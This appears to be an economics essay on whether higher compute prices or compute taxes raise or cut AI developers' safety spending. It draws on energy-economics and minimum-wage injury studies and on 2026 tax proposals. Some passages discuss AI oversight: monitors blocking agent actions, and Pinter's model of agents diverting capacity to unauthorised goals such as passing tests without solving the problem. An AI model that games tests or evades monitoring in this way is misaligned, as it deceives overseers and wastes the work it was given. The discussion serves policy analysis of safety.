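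Anthropic's oversight figures suggest that some safety costs grow only in step with use. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that a real-time monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of their actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Like the monitoring of customers, this oversight takes compute roughly in proportion to use, which corresponds to a θ at the boundary. However, it may be less thorough than it should be, since staff may only have time for 50 reviews. 박 notes that checking this system from outside would require published detection rates for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to get past it.

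The cost of a given safeguard can also fall quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described filters that cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, but needed 23.7 percent more inference compute. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic researchers made the filters about 40 times cheaper to run than a baseline version. The far more efficient safety training method found by automated researchers is another example. Both savings came mostly from better methods, although the second also shows stronger systems lowering the cost of making other systems safe, as in the last row of the table.

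On balance, the recent evidence supports a positive θ but does not show whether it is above or below α/β. The answer may well depend on the kind of safety work, with θ above α/β for containing systems with new cyber skills and below it for training them to refuse harmful requests. A developer could find out more by setting a fixed target, such as catching 99 percent of a standard set of planted misbehaviours, and reporting how much monitoring compute it needs to meet it with each new model. If the developer kept the monitoring method the same, the trend would reflect the models' capability rather than progress in safety research.

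## What have other industries shown when one input became dearer?

Economists have studied similar questions in other industries for half a century, though nobody has yet linked compute prices to developers' safety spending. Manufacturers can save energy by buying better equipment, much as a developer might make up for less compute with more safety work. Many researchers have estimated how manufacturers' use of equipment changes when energy becomes more expensive. Others have measured how raising the minimum wage affects workplace injuries.

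### Energy and capital

*Technology, Prices, and the Derived Demand for Energy* (Berndt and Wood, 1975) estimated a translog cost function for US manufacturing and found that energy and capital were complements, so manufacturers used less of both when energy became more expensive. This was controversial, partly because engineers thought factories saved energy by adding equipment. *Intercountry translog model of energy substitution responses* (Griffin and Gregory, 1976) applied the same method to several countries and found that energy and capital were substitutes in the long run.

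The table compares the two studies. Its figure for Berndt and Wood comes from *Engineering and Econometric Approaches to Industrial Energy Conservation and Capital Formation* (1977), their later re-estimate using the same data. That paper also reports Griffin and Gregory's elasticities.

| | Berndt and Wood | Griffin and Gregory |
|---|---|---|
| Data | US manufacturing, every year from 1947 to 1971 | Manufacturing in nine countries in 1955, 1960, 1965 and 1969 |
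| Observations | 25 | 36 |
| Inputs | Capital, labour, energy, materials | Capital, labour, energy |
| Change in US capital use when energy becomes 1 percent dearer, at constant output | −0.31% | +0.13% |

Griffin and Gregory's estimate for the United States is imprecise. Their elasticity for the reverse effect, of capital's price on energy use, is 0.15, with a 95 percent range from about −0.13 to 0.43, so their data do not rule out that energy and capital are complements.

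Berndt and Wood explained how engineers could be right about equipment while the total effect was negative. They grouped energy and capital in a bundle, like the earlier bundle of compute and safety testing. Within the bundle, a 1 percent rise in the energy price increases capital use by 0.13 percent, because better equipment saves energy. But the price rise also makes the bundle more expensive, so manufacturers replace some of it with labour and materials, which cuts capital use by 0.44 percent.

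The size of that cut depends on Berndt and Wood's use of a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets the elasticity between the bundle and the other inputs at one. Since the bundle makes up about a tenth of costs, that assumption makes energy and capital complements unless the elasticity between them exceeds 0.9, and the estimate was about 0.26. Neither of the two tests they report rejected the model at the 1 percent level, but one would have rejected it at the more usual 5 percent level. When they used a more flexible function and Canadian data, the two effects almost cancelled. A 1 percent rise in the energy price reduced capital use by 0.015 percent in Ontario and 0.002 percent in British Columbia, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

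### Why the studies disagree

Griffin and Gregory attributed the disagreement to how long manufacturers had to adjust. Yearly data from one country mostly show how manufacturers respond before they can replace their machines. Differences in energy prices between countries can last for decades, so manufacturers where energy is expensive have had time to install equipment that uses less of it. If this is right, both studies could be correct, one about the short run and the other about the long run.

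Berndt and Wood argued that Griffin and Gregory got a different result because they left out materials. A manufacturer facing higher energy prices can buy more finished parts and do less of the work itself, which reduces its use of capital, labour and energy together. Griffin and Gregory's estimate covers only those three inputs and misses this reduction. If a 1 percent rise in the combined cost of the three inputs reduces their use by 0.5 percent, the corrected effect of higher energy prices on capital use is still positive, at 0.065 percent. If it reduces their use by 1.5 percent, the effect is −0.065 percent. Berndt and Wood chose these values for illustration, so the correction shows only that the sign could change. Griffin replied in 1981 that energy and capital were still complements in Berndt and Wood's own data even with materials left out, according to Broadstock, Hunt and Sorrell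 (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*.

Frondel and Schmidt (2002), in *The Capital-Energy Controversy*, argue that cost shares explain the different translog results better than the type of data does. In a translog cost function, the effect of a 1 percent rise in the energy price is

% change in capital = energy's cost share + (interaction coefficient / capital's cost share)

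The interaction coefficient measures how the energy price affects capital's share of cost. If it is close to zero, the estimated effect is simply energy's cost share. Energy made up about 13 percent of cost in Griffin and Gregory's US data, and their estimate was 0.13. Counting materials lowers energy's share to about 5 percent, so a slightly negative coefficient is enough to change the finding from substitutes to complements. This problem would be worse for AI developers. If compute were 60 percent of cost, a translog study with an interaction coefficient of zero would find that a 1 percent rise in the price of compute increased safety input by 0.6 percent.

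The results also depend on how capital is defined. *Capital-energy substitution in US manufacturing* (Field and Grebenstein, 1980) separated physical capital from working capital, which includes money tied up in the business. It found that physical capital was mostly a complement to energy, while working capital was largely a substitute. A study of "safety input" could miss a similar difference if it combined the testing of new models with research that needs few chips.

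### Hundreds of estimates

Further research did not settle whether energy and capital are complements or substitutes. Broadstock and colleagues collected more than 200 estimates from about 100 papers, of which roughly 40 percent indicated complements and 60 percent substitutes. Even studies that used Berndt and Wood's original data produced elasticities ranging from −3.94 to 10.84.

Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2008), in *Capital-energy substitution and shifts in factor demand*, used a meta-analysis, a statistical comparison of existing studies, to separate real differences from differences in method. After adjusting for method, they found that energy and capital were substitutes "without exception" across the regions and periods they examined. The working-paper version, *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand* (2006), was more cautious. It used 155 estimates of how capital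 use responds to energy prices and treated yearly, panel and cross-section data as showing the short, medium and long run. (Panel data follow several regions or industries over time, while cross-section data compare them at one moment.)

| Effect of a 1 percent rise in the energy price | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in capital use | +0.17% | +0.05% | +0.52% |
| 95 percent range | −0.04 to 0.37 | −0.09 to 0.20 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
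| Morishima elasticity | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.21 |

These results support Griffin and Gregory's explanation, since only the long-run change in capital use is statistically distinguishable from zero. They count against Berndt and Wood's explanation, which implies that studies that left out materials should find more substitution. With other differences between the studies held constant, those studies found less. Broadstock and colleagues found more, but they did not control for those differences.

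However, in the working paper the long-run figure depends on only eleven estimates from two cross-section studies, one of which is about American farming.

A price rise may also push the spending ratio in one direction at first and the other later. With a short-run Morishima elasticity of 0.64, a 1 percent rise in the energy price raises spending on energy relative to capital by 0.36 percent. With a long-run elasticity of 1.21, it lowers the ratio by 0.21 percent, although the uncertainty range for the long run includes no change. A developer's spending on compute relative to safety could reverse in the same way.

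If a developer's safety input is mainly staff, labour may be a better comparison than capital. Berndt (1978), in *Aggregate Energy, Efficiency and Productivity Measurement*, reports that all published studies he knew of found energy and labour to be substitutes. In the US manufacturing data, a 1 percent rise in the energy price increased the use of labour by about 0.03 percent. This effect is small mainly because energy is a small share of cost, and dividing the effect by that share gives an Allen elasticity of about 0.6. For a developer with 60 percent of its costs in compute, the same elasticity would mean that a 1 percent rise in the compute price increased staff by almost 0.4 percent at constant output.

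But the energy studies hold output constant, so they don't measure the scale effect. With η at 2, that effect would turn the developer's 0.4 percent increase in staff into a cut of about 0.8 percent. A 1 percent rise in the energy price would reduce a manufacturer's sales by only about 0.1 percent.

### Minimum wages and injuries

Research on minimum wages has measured safety directly. *Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries* (Davies, Park and Stansbury, 2026) uses all claims made from 2000 to 2019 to California's workers' compensation system, which insures employees against workplace injuries. It compares places with different minimum wages, and occupations in which the minimum wage affected more or fewer workers. In an occupation and metropolitan area fully exposed to the change, a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised the injury rate by 7.2 percent.

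Among low-wage workers generally, injuries rose by about 4 percent, or roughly two more per 1,000 workers a year, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026). For fully exposed workers, an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Gordon Tullock was right* (2025) quotes, put the increase at 11 percent, but that estimate was later revised. The revised estimate still showed an increase, but such a large revision is a reason not to rely too much on the exact size.

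Two studies of US employers found that workplace injuries increased where the minimum wage rose. Qing Liu and three colleagues compared changes in injuries at workplaces where the minimum wage rose sharply with changes elsewhere. According to their abstract, discussed in himaginary's (2025) Japanese blog post *最低賃金が職場の安全に及ぼす意図せざる結果*, a large increase raised the rate of recorded cases by 4.6 percent, and the effect lasted into the medium run. Hradil, in a working paper from the Prague institute CERGE-EI, used state minimum wages from 1996 to 2013 and also found more injuries and illnesses where they rose.

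LaFiandra and Schwab studied accident inspections and the restaurant industry and reached the opposite conclusion, that higher minimum wages improve safety. Both findings could be true, because inspectors presumably look into only a small fraction of accidents, mostly serious ones, whereas compensation claims also include sore backs and strained wrists. Some of the rise in California's claims might come from workers reporting more of their injuries, since compensation for lost pay is usually higher when wages are higher. But Liu and colleagues used employers' records and still found an increase, so more reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

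### Tighter budgets, faster work or different workers

One possible reason for the extra injuries is that employers who have to pay higher wages save on safety. Hradil suggests that firms avoid layoffs by investing less in aspects of a job other than pay. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect at firms that were more likely to be short of money and at firms that could not easily dismiss workers, which fits the idea that tight budgets lead firms to cut safety. But these firms also had more reason to make their employees work faster, and the studies measured injuries rather than spending on safety.

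Davies and colleagues think faster work is a likely cause, because injuries from cumulative physical strain rose particularly sharply. An employer that pays more for an hour of work tries to get more out of that hour, and it can do so without cutting its safety budget.

A higher minimum wage could instead reduce injuries. Better pay makes people less likely to quit, so more workers know the job and its dangers. Employers may also buy machines to do some of the work, which often makes a workplace safer. These effects might explain why Liu and colleagues found tentative signs that *small* minimum wage increases reduce injuries. A small increase may be enough to keep experienced workers without straining the firm's finances much.

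The budget explanation applies fairly directly to AI developers. It suggests that a developer that is losing money and cannot easily raise more would cut safety work first, while a richer one might not cut it at all. AI developers may also rush their work when compute is expensive, shortening test runs or using a cheaper model for monitoring to get more from each hour on a chip. Testing could then get worse even if a developer's safety staff and safety share stayed the same. The workforce explanation applies less well, because paying more for chips does not improve them the way higher wages can make a workforce more experienced and less likely to quit.

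### From injuries to disasters

Workplace injuries are common. LaFiandra and Schwab cite 2.8 million nonfatal injuries and illnesses and 5,333 deaths in the United States in 2019. MIT Sloan's *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries* reports that the California study had more than 13 million claims. A researcher comparing two groups needs roughly 1,600 injuries in each to distinguish a 7 percent difference from chance. If ten AI developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year, there would be about one disaster per decade, which is too few for anyone to detect a 7 percent change in that risk by counting them.

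Researchers could instead count smaller failures that are common enough to analyze statistically, such as the transcripts that a developer's monitoring system flags. But a change in minor failures may be a poor guide to major ones. The injuries that rose most in California came from repeated strain, and an employer that prevented all of them could still have a gas explosion.

Employers also bear part of the cost of injuries. An injured worker is absent, may quit or demand higher pay, and can raise the employer's insurance premium. Injuries apparently still rose in California when labour became more expensive, so bearing part of the cost did not fully protect workers. A developer would bear a much smaller share of the harm from a large AI disaster, and most victims would have no contract with it through which to demand more safety. This suggests that a price rise could threaten a developer's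 safety work more than an employer's. But a disaster could also destroy the developer, whereas a restaurant normally survives a cook's injury. A developer that takes this risk seriously has a strong reason to protect its safety work, even if it ignores harm to others.

A higher compute price can lead a developer to build a weaker and less dangerous system, whereas a higher minimum wage does not make kitchen knives any less dangerous. This may be the most important difference between AI and these other industries.

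## Would a tax on compute raise safety?

A tax on compute raises the price developers pay and generates government revenue. The higher price can reduce spending on safety, but in the examples below, a small part of the revenue would be enough to offset the reduction.

### The price effect and the revenue

A developer with a fixed budget and σ at 0.5 spends 90 on compute and 10 on safety staff. If a 20 percent tax raises the price of compute by 20 percent, the developer's safety spending falls by about 0.8, as calculated earlier. Its compute spending rises to 90.8, of which about 15 is tax. Roughly 5 percent of the tax revenue would restore the lost safety spending.

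| Situation | Safety spending after the tax | Tax revenue | Revenue needed to restore safety spending to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output (η = 0) | 10.9 | 17.8 | None |
| Fixed budget (η = 1) | 9.2 | 15.1 | 5% |
| Adjustable scale (η = 2) | 7.8 | 12.8 | 17% |

These percentages assume that every dollar the government spends adds a dollar to safety, which a plain grant would not do. If the government gave the fixed-budget developer 0.8 for safety work, the developer could cut its own safety spending and treat the grant as ordinary income. Total safety spending would then rise by only 0.07. A subsidy on each hour of safety work is more effective because it makes extra hours cheaper. A 14 percent subsidy would bring the developer back to 10 units of safety input and cost 1.4, about 9 percent of the revenue.

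The government could also spend all 15 on safety research outside the company. Total safety spending would rise from 10 to 24, although some of the money would go to higher pay because researchers are scarce. If pay had to rise by one percent to attract one percent more staff, 2.4 times the spending would pay for only about 1.6 times the staff.

The calculation also assumes that sellers of compute pass on the whole tax to developers. If sellers cannot quickly change how much they supply, they have to lower their pre-tax price to sell all their compute, and developers pay about as much as before. Safety spending would then hardly change, though the government would still collect revenue.

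A long-term contract protects a developer less from a tax on compute than from a rise in the market price of compute. If the tax applies to every hour of use, anyone who rents the chips has to pay it too, so the developer gains nothing from having the contract.

More safety spending does not guarantee a better outcome when developers compete. In the earlier contest between two developers with θ = 0, a 20 percent tax lowers the chance of no disaster from 64 to 62 percent. Public research that made safety work 9.5 percent more productive would cancel this loss, and research that made it twice as productive would raise the chance to 75 percent. In the example with θ = 1.5, the tax alone raises the chance from 87.1 to 87.3 percent, and the tax combined with a doubling of safety productivity raises it to 90.4 percent. The developers respond to the better methods by cutting safety's share of their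 compute from 50 to 35 percent, so part of the benefit goes into stronger systems. Nobody knows how much it would cost to double the productivity of safety work.

### Jones's question

The growth economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of the 1965 model) suggested combining the two parts of the policy. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) ends with the question, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computation. In slides from July 2025, Jones listed the tax under the question of how to make AI labs take account of the risks they impose on others. He doesn't analyse the tax in either document.

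What Jones does analyse is how much a society should spend on reducing the risk. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of that a society should actually spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best choice satisfies

spending on safety / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

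Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of 180 years, the ratio is 1.8 percent. The July slides reach the same 1.8 percent with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent, which suggests that the evidence leaves both numbers uncertain.

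The full model's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year. Across ten million simulations with other values, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

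A compute tax could not pay for a programme on Jones's scale, but it could easily multiply current spending on safety research. Even 1 percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. A 20 percent tax would raise that much only if taxable compute purchases came to about $1.45 trillion a year, some 36 times the rate at which Anthropic was buying compute in the third quarter of 2026. On Anthropic's purchases alone, the tax would raise almost $2 billion a quarter, at least five times what the company probably spent on compute for safety research.

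### The cost of taxing an input

Economists tend to dislike taxes on inputs because they lead producers to use less of the input than would be efficient. The economist Brian Albrecht made this objection in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). According to a reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, Albrecht advised anyone who cares about output, total surplus or deadweight loss to "stay away from this". Deadweight loss is what buyers and sellers lose beyond the revenue the government gains.

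In the 90/10 example with η = 2, the tax cuts compute use from 90 to 64 units. The usual approximation for deadweight loss is half the tax on each unit no longer bought, which comes to 2.6. Since the tax raises 12.8, each dollar of revenue costs the economy another 20 cents. The loss would be larger if developers already charge well above their costs.

This sum leaves out any harm that AI does to outsiders. If each unit of compute imposed an expected harm worth more than 10 percent of its price, the harm avoided would exceed the deadweight loss, and the tax would be worthwhile even if the government wasted nothing and funded no safety research. But the tax would be a crude way to charge developers for risk, because it applies equally to compute used for testing a model and compute used for making it stronger.

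The blog Bayesian Investor concedes the deadweight loss and mostly accepts that Albrecht's objection is strong in normal times, but it defends the tax as a way to raise revenue in an emergency. If AI suddenly replaced many workers, governments would lose income tax just as more people needed support, which could cause a debt crisis. The blog proposes a temporary compute tax for that situation, if a 30 percent value-added tax, a 2 percent land tax and a 35 percent corporate tax still left a gap of a trillion dollars. It regards slower adoption of robots as a minor bonus. Neither Albrecht nor the blog discusses whether the tax would make AI systems safer.

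The blog acknowledges that a tax could push compute abroad, although data centres take years to move and some need to be near their users. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Republican senator Mike Rounds similarly warns that a tax would slow American development and shift decisions to China. Relocation would reduce the revenue from a tax meant to fund safety, and it could undermine a tax meant to reduce risk by moving that risk to countries with weaker rules.

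### The proposals of 2026

The proposal furthest along in the US Congress is a draft bill from Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. He set out the idea in a white paper in August (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*), and the draft text followed on 23 October. The bill would put an excise tax on data centre operators to fund help for workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It would also end several tax breaks for data centres, including faster write-offs for equipment and credits for research and development. Ending these tax breaks would raise the cost of compute, just as a new tax would.

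Other proposals are less developed. Roll Call describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for a tax on the energy that data centres use, Representative Greg Casar's proposal for a token tax, and Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow's proposal for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships. President Trump announced in November that he would tax US companies that build data centres abroad (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). Such a tax could make it harder for companies to avoid a domestic compute tax by moving abroad, but on its own it gives them a reason to build in the United States.

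The Democrats' proposals are about jobs, inequality and public revenue, and none of them, as described, would fund AI safety research. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) catalogues possible taxes, including taxes on computer equipment, chips, data centres and tokens. Its reasons for taxing AI are public revenue, the burdens that data centres place on communities, layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power. They don't include funding safety research either. A revenue tax could still affect safety through prices, and the effect would depend on what is taxed.

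A tax on the tokens customers buy could make research cheaper for a developer. When a developer uses chips for research, it gives up the money it could have earned by using them to serve customers. The tax reduces those forgone earnings, so research becomes more attractive. Both capability and safety research would gain compute, but capability research would probably get most of it because it is much larger. A tax on chips or electricity would not have this effect, because it applies to research as well as to serving customers.

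### When a charge on AI capacity raises welfare

In models of safety spending, such as the one in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026), AI is usually a product that firms make safer or less safe. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) instead models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of this capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a test without solving the underlying problem. Diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm.

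Each agent values both its firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task, so market prices can restrain it. If agents divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. The risk of a common loss, however, encourages diversion because it reduces profits but not the agent's score.

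When firms install more AI capacity, wages rise, which encourages diversion. A common loss also becomes more likely, and that higher risk encourages further diversion. Each firm ignores these three effects when it decides how much capacity to install. In a one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in capacity therefore raises welfare, provided that agents divert something and the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. In Pinter's example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 but benefits society by only 0.141, and the best amount of capacity is 14 percent less than what firms choose.

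With two sectors, more capacity can be good. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and people use the two together. Software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity and device agents 0.25 percent. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, and the software agents divert less. The table shows the changes, per unit of charge, when the government introduces a small charge on capacity and returns the receipts to households.

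| Charge on | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices only | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on devices alone does harm because it shrinks the sector whose growth keeps software agents at work. A charge on both software and devices still helps, since the gain from less software capacity outweighs the loss from less device capacity. It also raised welfare in all 27 variations of the agents' rewards that Pinter tried. But the gain is tiny. A common charge of 10 percent of the average cost of installing another unit was equivalent to a 0.047 percent rise in consumption.

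The result for devices depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two products, not between compute and safety input. Extra devices raise the price of software a lot when buyers cannot easily replace one product with the other, but only a little when they can. Wages rise in both cases, which makes useful software work less profitable. The wage effect outweighs the price effect when the elasticity is above 1 + 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the percentage by which output rises with one percent more labour. In the example ℓ is 0.4, so the boundary is 3.5. Above it, more device capacity cannot reduce total diversion, and a small coordinated cut in capacity raises welfare in any sector where agents divert.

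Pinter also lets firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for useless work. If every firm verifies more and keeps its capacity, agents do more useful work and production rises. Wages then rise too, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the improvement, so the extra verification may not be worth its cost. If firms instead move a little money from capacity to verification, better control makes up for the smaller capacity and useful output stays about the same. Wages therefore do not rise, but diversion and the risk of a common loss fall, and welfare rises.

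That shift resembles a compute tax that pays for safety work. The capacity charges in the table instead return the money to households, leaving only the small price effect. The verification result suggests that using the money for control would add to the benefit, though the size of the benefit is unknown. As a rough check, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and got a diversion of 1 to 7 percent of capacity, far below the 61 percent in the two-sector example. These values are only guesses by language models about AI systems, and setting different tax rates for different sectors would take much better data.

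### Rewarding developers that pass an audit

A government can also make the price of compute depend on what a developer does about safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* recommended discounts for passing a safety audit, though Jensen and colleagues were still studying them and had no results yet. The 90/10 example shows why such discounts could be powerful.

Suppose the government waives the 20 percent tax for developers that pass an audit, and passing takes 20 units of safety input instead of 10. With a fixed budget and σ at 0.5, a developer that passes can buy 20 units of safety input and 80 of compute. One that does not pass buys less of both, 9.2 units of safety input and 75.7 of compute, because the tax takes 15 of its budget. If passing took more than 29 units of safety input, the developer would do better to pay the tax.

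The same tax rate that cut safety spending by 8 percent could thus make a developer triple it. The threat of the tax works because compute takes up so much of the budget that the tax bill would exceed all of the original safety spending. The threat would be weaker for a developer with little compute. If every developer passes, the government also collects nothing for public research.

The effect on safety depends largely on the audit, because developers will spend money on whatever it measures. If it counts safety staff, developers will hire more of them, but their systems won't necessarily be safer. Testing the systems themselves measures safety more directly, though a developer that knows the tests can train its systems to pass them. The audit also has to become stricter as systems grow more capable, or developers will get the discount for safety work that is no longer adequate to the danger.

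A minimum safety standard works similarly, but a developer that falls short faces a ban or a penalty instead of losing a discount. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier tends to invest too little in safety because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit. A minimum standard raises this investment, but a strict one also cuts profits, which could slow adoption or make the supplier leave the market. Laufer and colleagues, using an earlier model with a single customer firm, found that weak standards could backfire. Tsoy does not find this when customers compete and bargain over fees.

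These models cover errors such as toxic answers and bad advice but explicitly exclude catastrophes, which changes how one should judge a supplier's exit. A travel agency loses a useful product when its supplier exits. In the earlier contest between two developers with θ = 0, however, one developer's exit raised the chance of no disaster from 64 to 83 percent.

### Who should give up the compute?

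A rule can directly require developers to spend a set share of their budgets on safety. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If a rule fixes safety's share of all spending, the developer behaves as if σ were 1, because a higher compute price can no longer change how it divides its budget. Safety spending then rises and falls only with total spending. A rule that fixes only safety's share of *compute* is easier to get around, since the developer can meet it and still cut safety staff.

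Gan asks whether the extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The model follows one developer from the point at which AI can automate coding until AI outperforms top experts. As in the earlier model of competing companies, this takes 18 months at full speed, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe, but can take only a limited amount of service from customers and cannot delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

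If the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, safety research also gets more time before each new level of capability, which in the baseline makes a unit of safety compute 25 percent more effective. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available to them once capability research is finished.

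The loss from that second delay depends on whether customers can use the released compute. The table compares the sources when the regulator has already raised safety to 14.8 percent of compute by taking compute from customers, who are left with 35.2 percent. Services are in the model's units, and the last column gives the fall in cumulative hazard.

| Source of the extra compute | Services lost per percentage point | Fall in hazard per unit of services lost |
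|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all released compute | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the compute freed when capability research ends, their share rises to 95 percent. The value of their services grows with the square root of their compute, so it jumps by 64 percent, and delaying that jump loses a lot of value. The compute for safety work should then come from customers' share. If customers can use none of the freed compute, their share only returns to 45 percent and the value of their services rises by 13 percent, so some of the compute for safety work should also come from capability research. The two sources are equally good when customers' share after research ends is 63.5 percent.

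This threshold depends on how the developer uses its compute now. When capability research has a large share, losing one percentage point delays it less. If that share is above 64 percent, the developer loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. The threshold also depends on how quickly the value of extra compute to customers falls. If it falls faster than the square root implies, taking more from customers hurts the developer sooner, and the threshold can rise above 100 percent.

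Gan's risk figures are based on judgment rather than measurement. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed and the 40 percent probability under stricter safety requirements both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats those requirements as a 12-month pause at the start and uses the drop in probability to set how productive safety research is. Under that assumption, taking compute from customers and using most of it early cuts the probability from 75 to 51 percent. In a less pessimistic case, it falls from 25 to 14 percent. The funding threshold is 63.5 percent in both cases, so the choice between using compute for customers and using it for research does not depend on the initial probability of catastrophe, though that probability does affect the size of the benefit.

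A plain compute tax lets the developer choose which uses of compute to cut. A company short of money would probably protect the compute that serves paying customers, while one in a close race would protect capability research. In the earlier model of competing companies, a required safety share can have the same weakness if companies take the compute for safety from customers and race faster.

### Telling safety work from capability work

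Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, propose limiting capability research directly. Under their plan, a developer would log every job on its chips, classify each one with the help of AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checked them. The developer would then move compute away from capability research. In their illustration, that research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, and most of the freed compute goes to customers.

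They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to prepare stronger measures. The estimate is rough, and a cap on one company would do little if its rivals kept going.

Safety compute is hard to identify, which is a problem for every measure that treats it differently from other compute. Dean and Larsen's strict rule, which counts mixed work as capability work, suits a cap on capability research but can do harm when developers must use a minimum share of their research compute for safety. Suppose a developer uses 6 percent of its research compute for pure safety work and 5 percent for work that makes models both safer and more useful. If it has to raise pure safety work to 11 percent,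 it can drop the mixed work and move that compute to pure safety work. Its reported safety research would almost double, but the share of compute used for work that improves safety would still be 11 percent.

A loose definition causes a different problem, because safety work that speeds up capabilities changes a rule's drawbacks. Gan compares a regulator that must fix the shares in advance with one that knows how safety research works. If safety work has no effect on capabilities, the first regulator's rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the second's. If safety work might affect capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the released compute. Knowing whether this spillover exists is more useful to the regulator than knowing whether safety research is productive.

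With a tax on every chip, officials only have to count chips. If the government exempts safety compute, they also have to decide which compute is used for safety. With the earlier compute intensities of 0.7 for performance and 0.3 for safety, and σ at 0.5, a 20 percent tax on all compute raises the ratio of safety work to performance work by 3.7 percent. With safety compute exempt, the ratio would rise by 6.6 percent, but developers would have a reason to call as much of their work as possible safety. The government could instead tax all compute and spend part of the revenue on safety research. It would then have to decide what counts as safety only for the projects it pays for.
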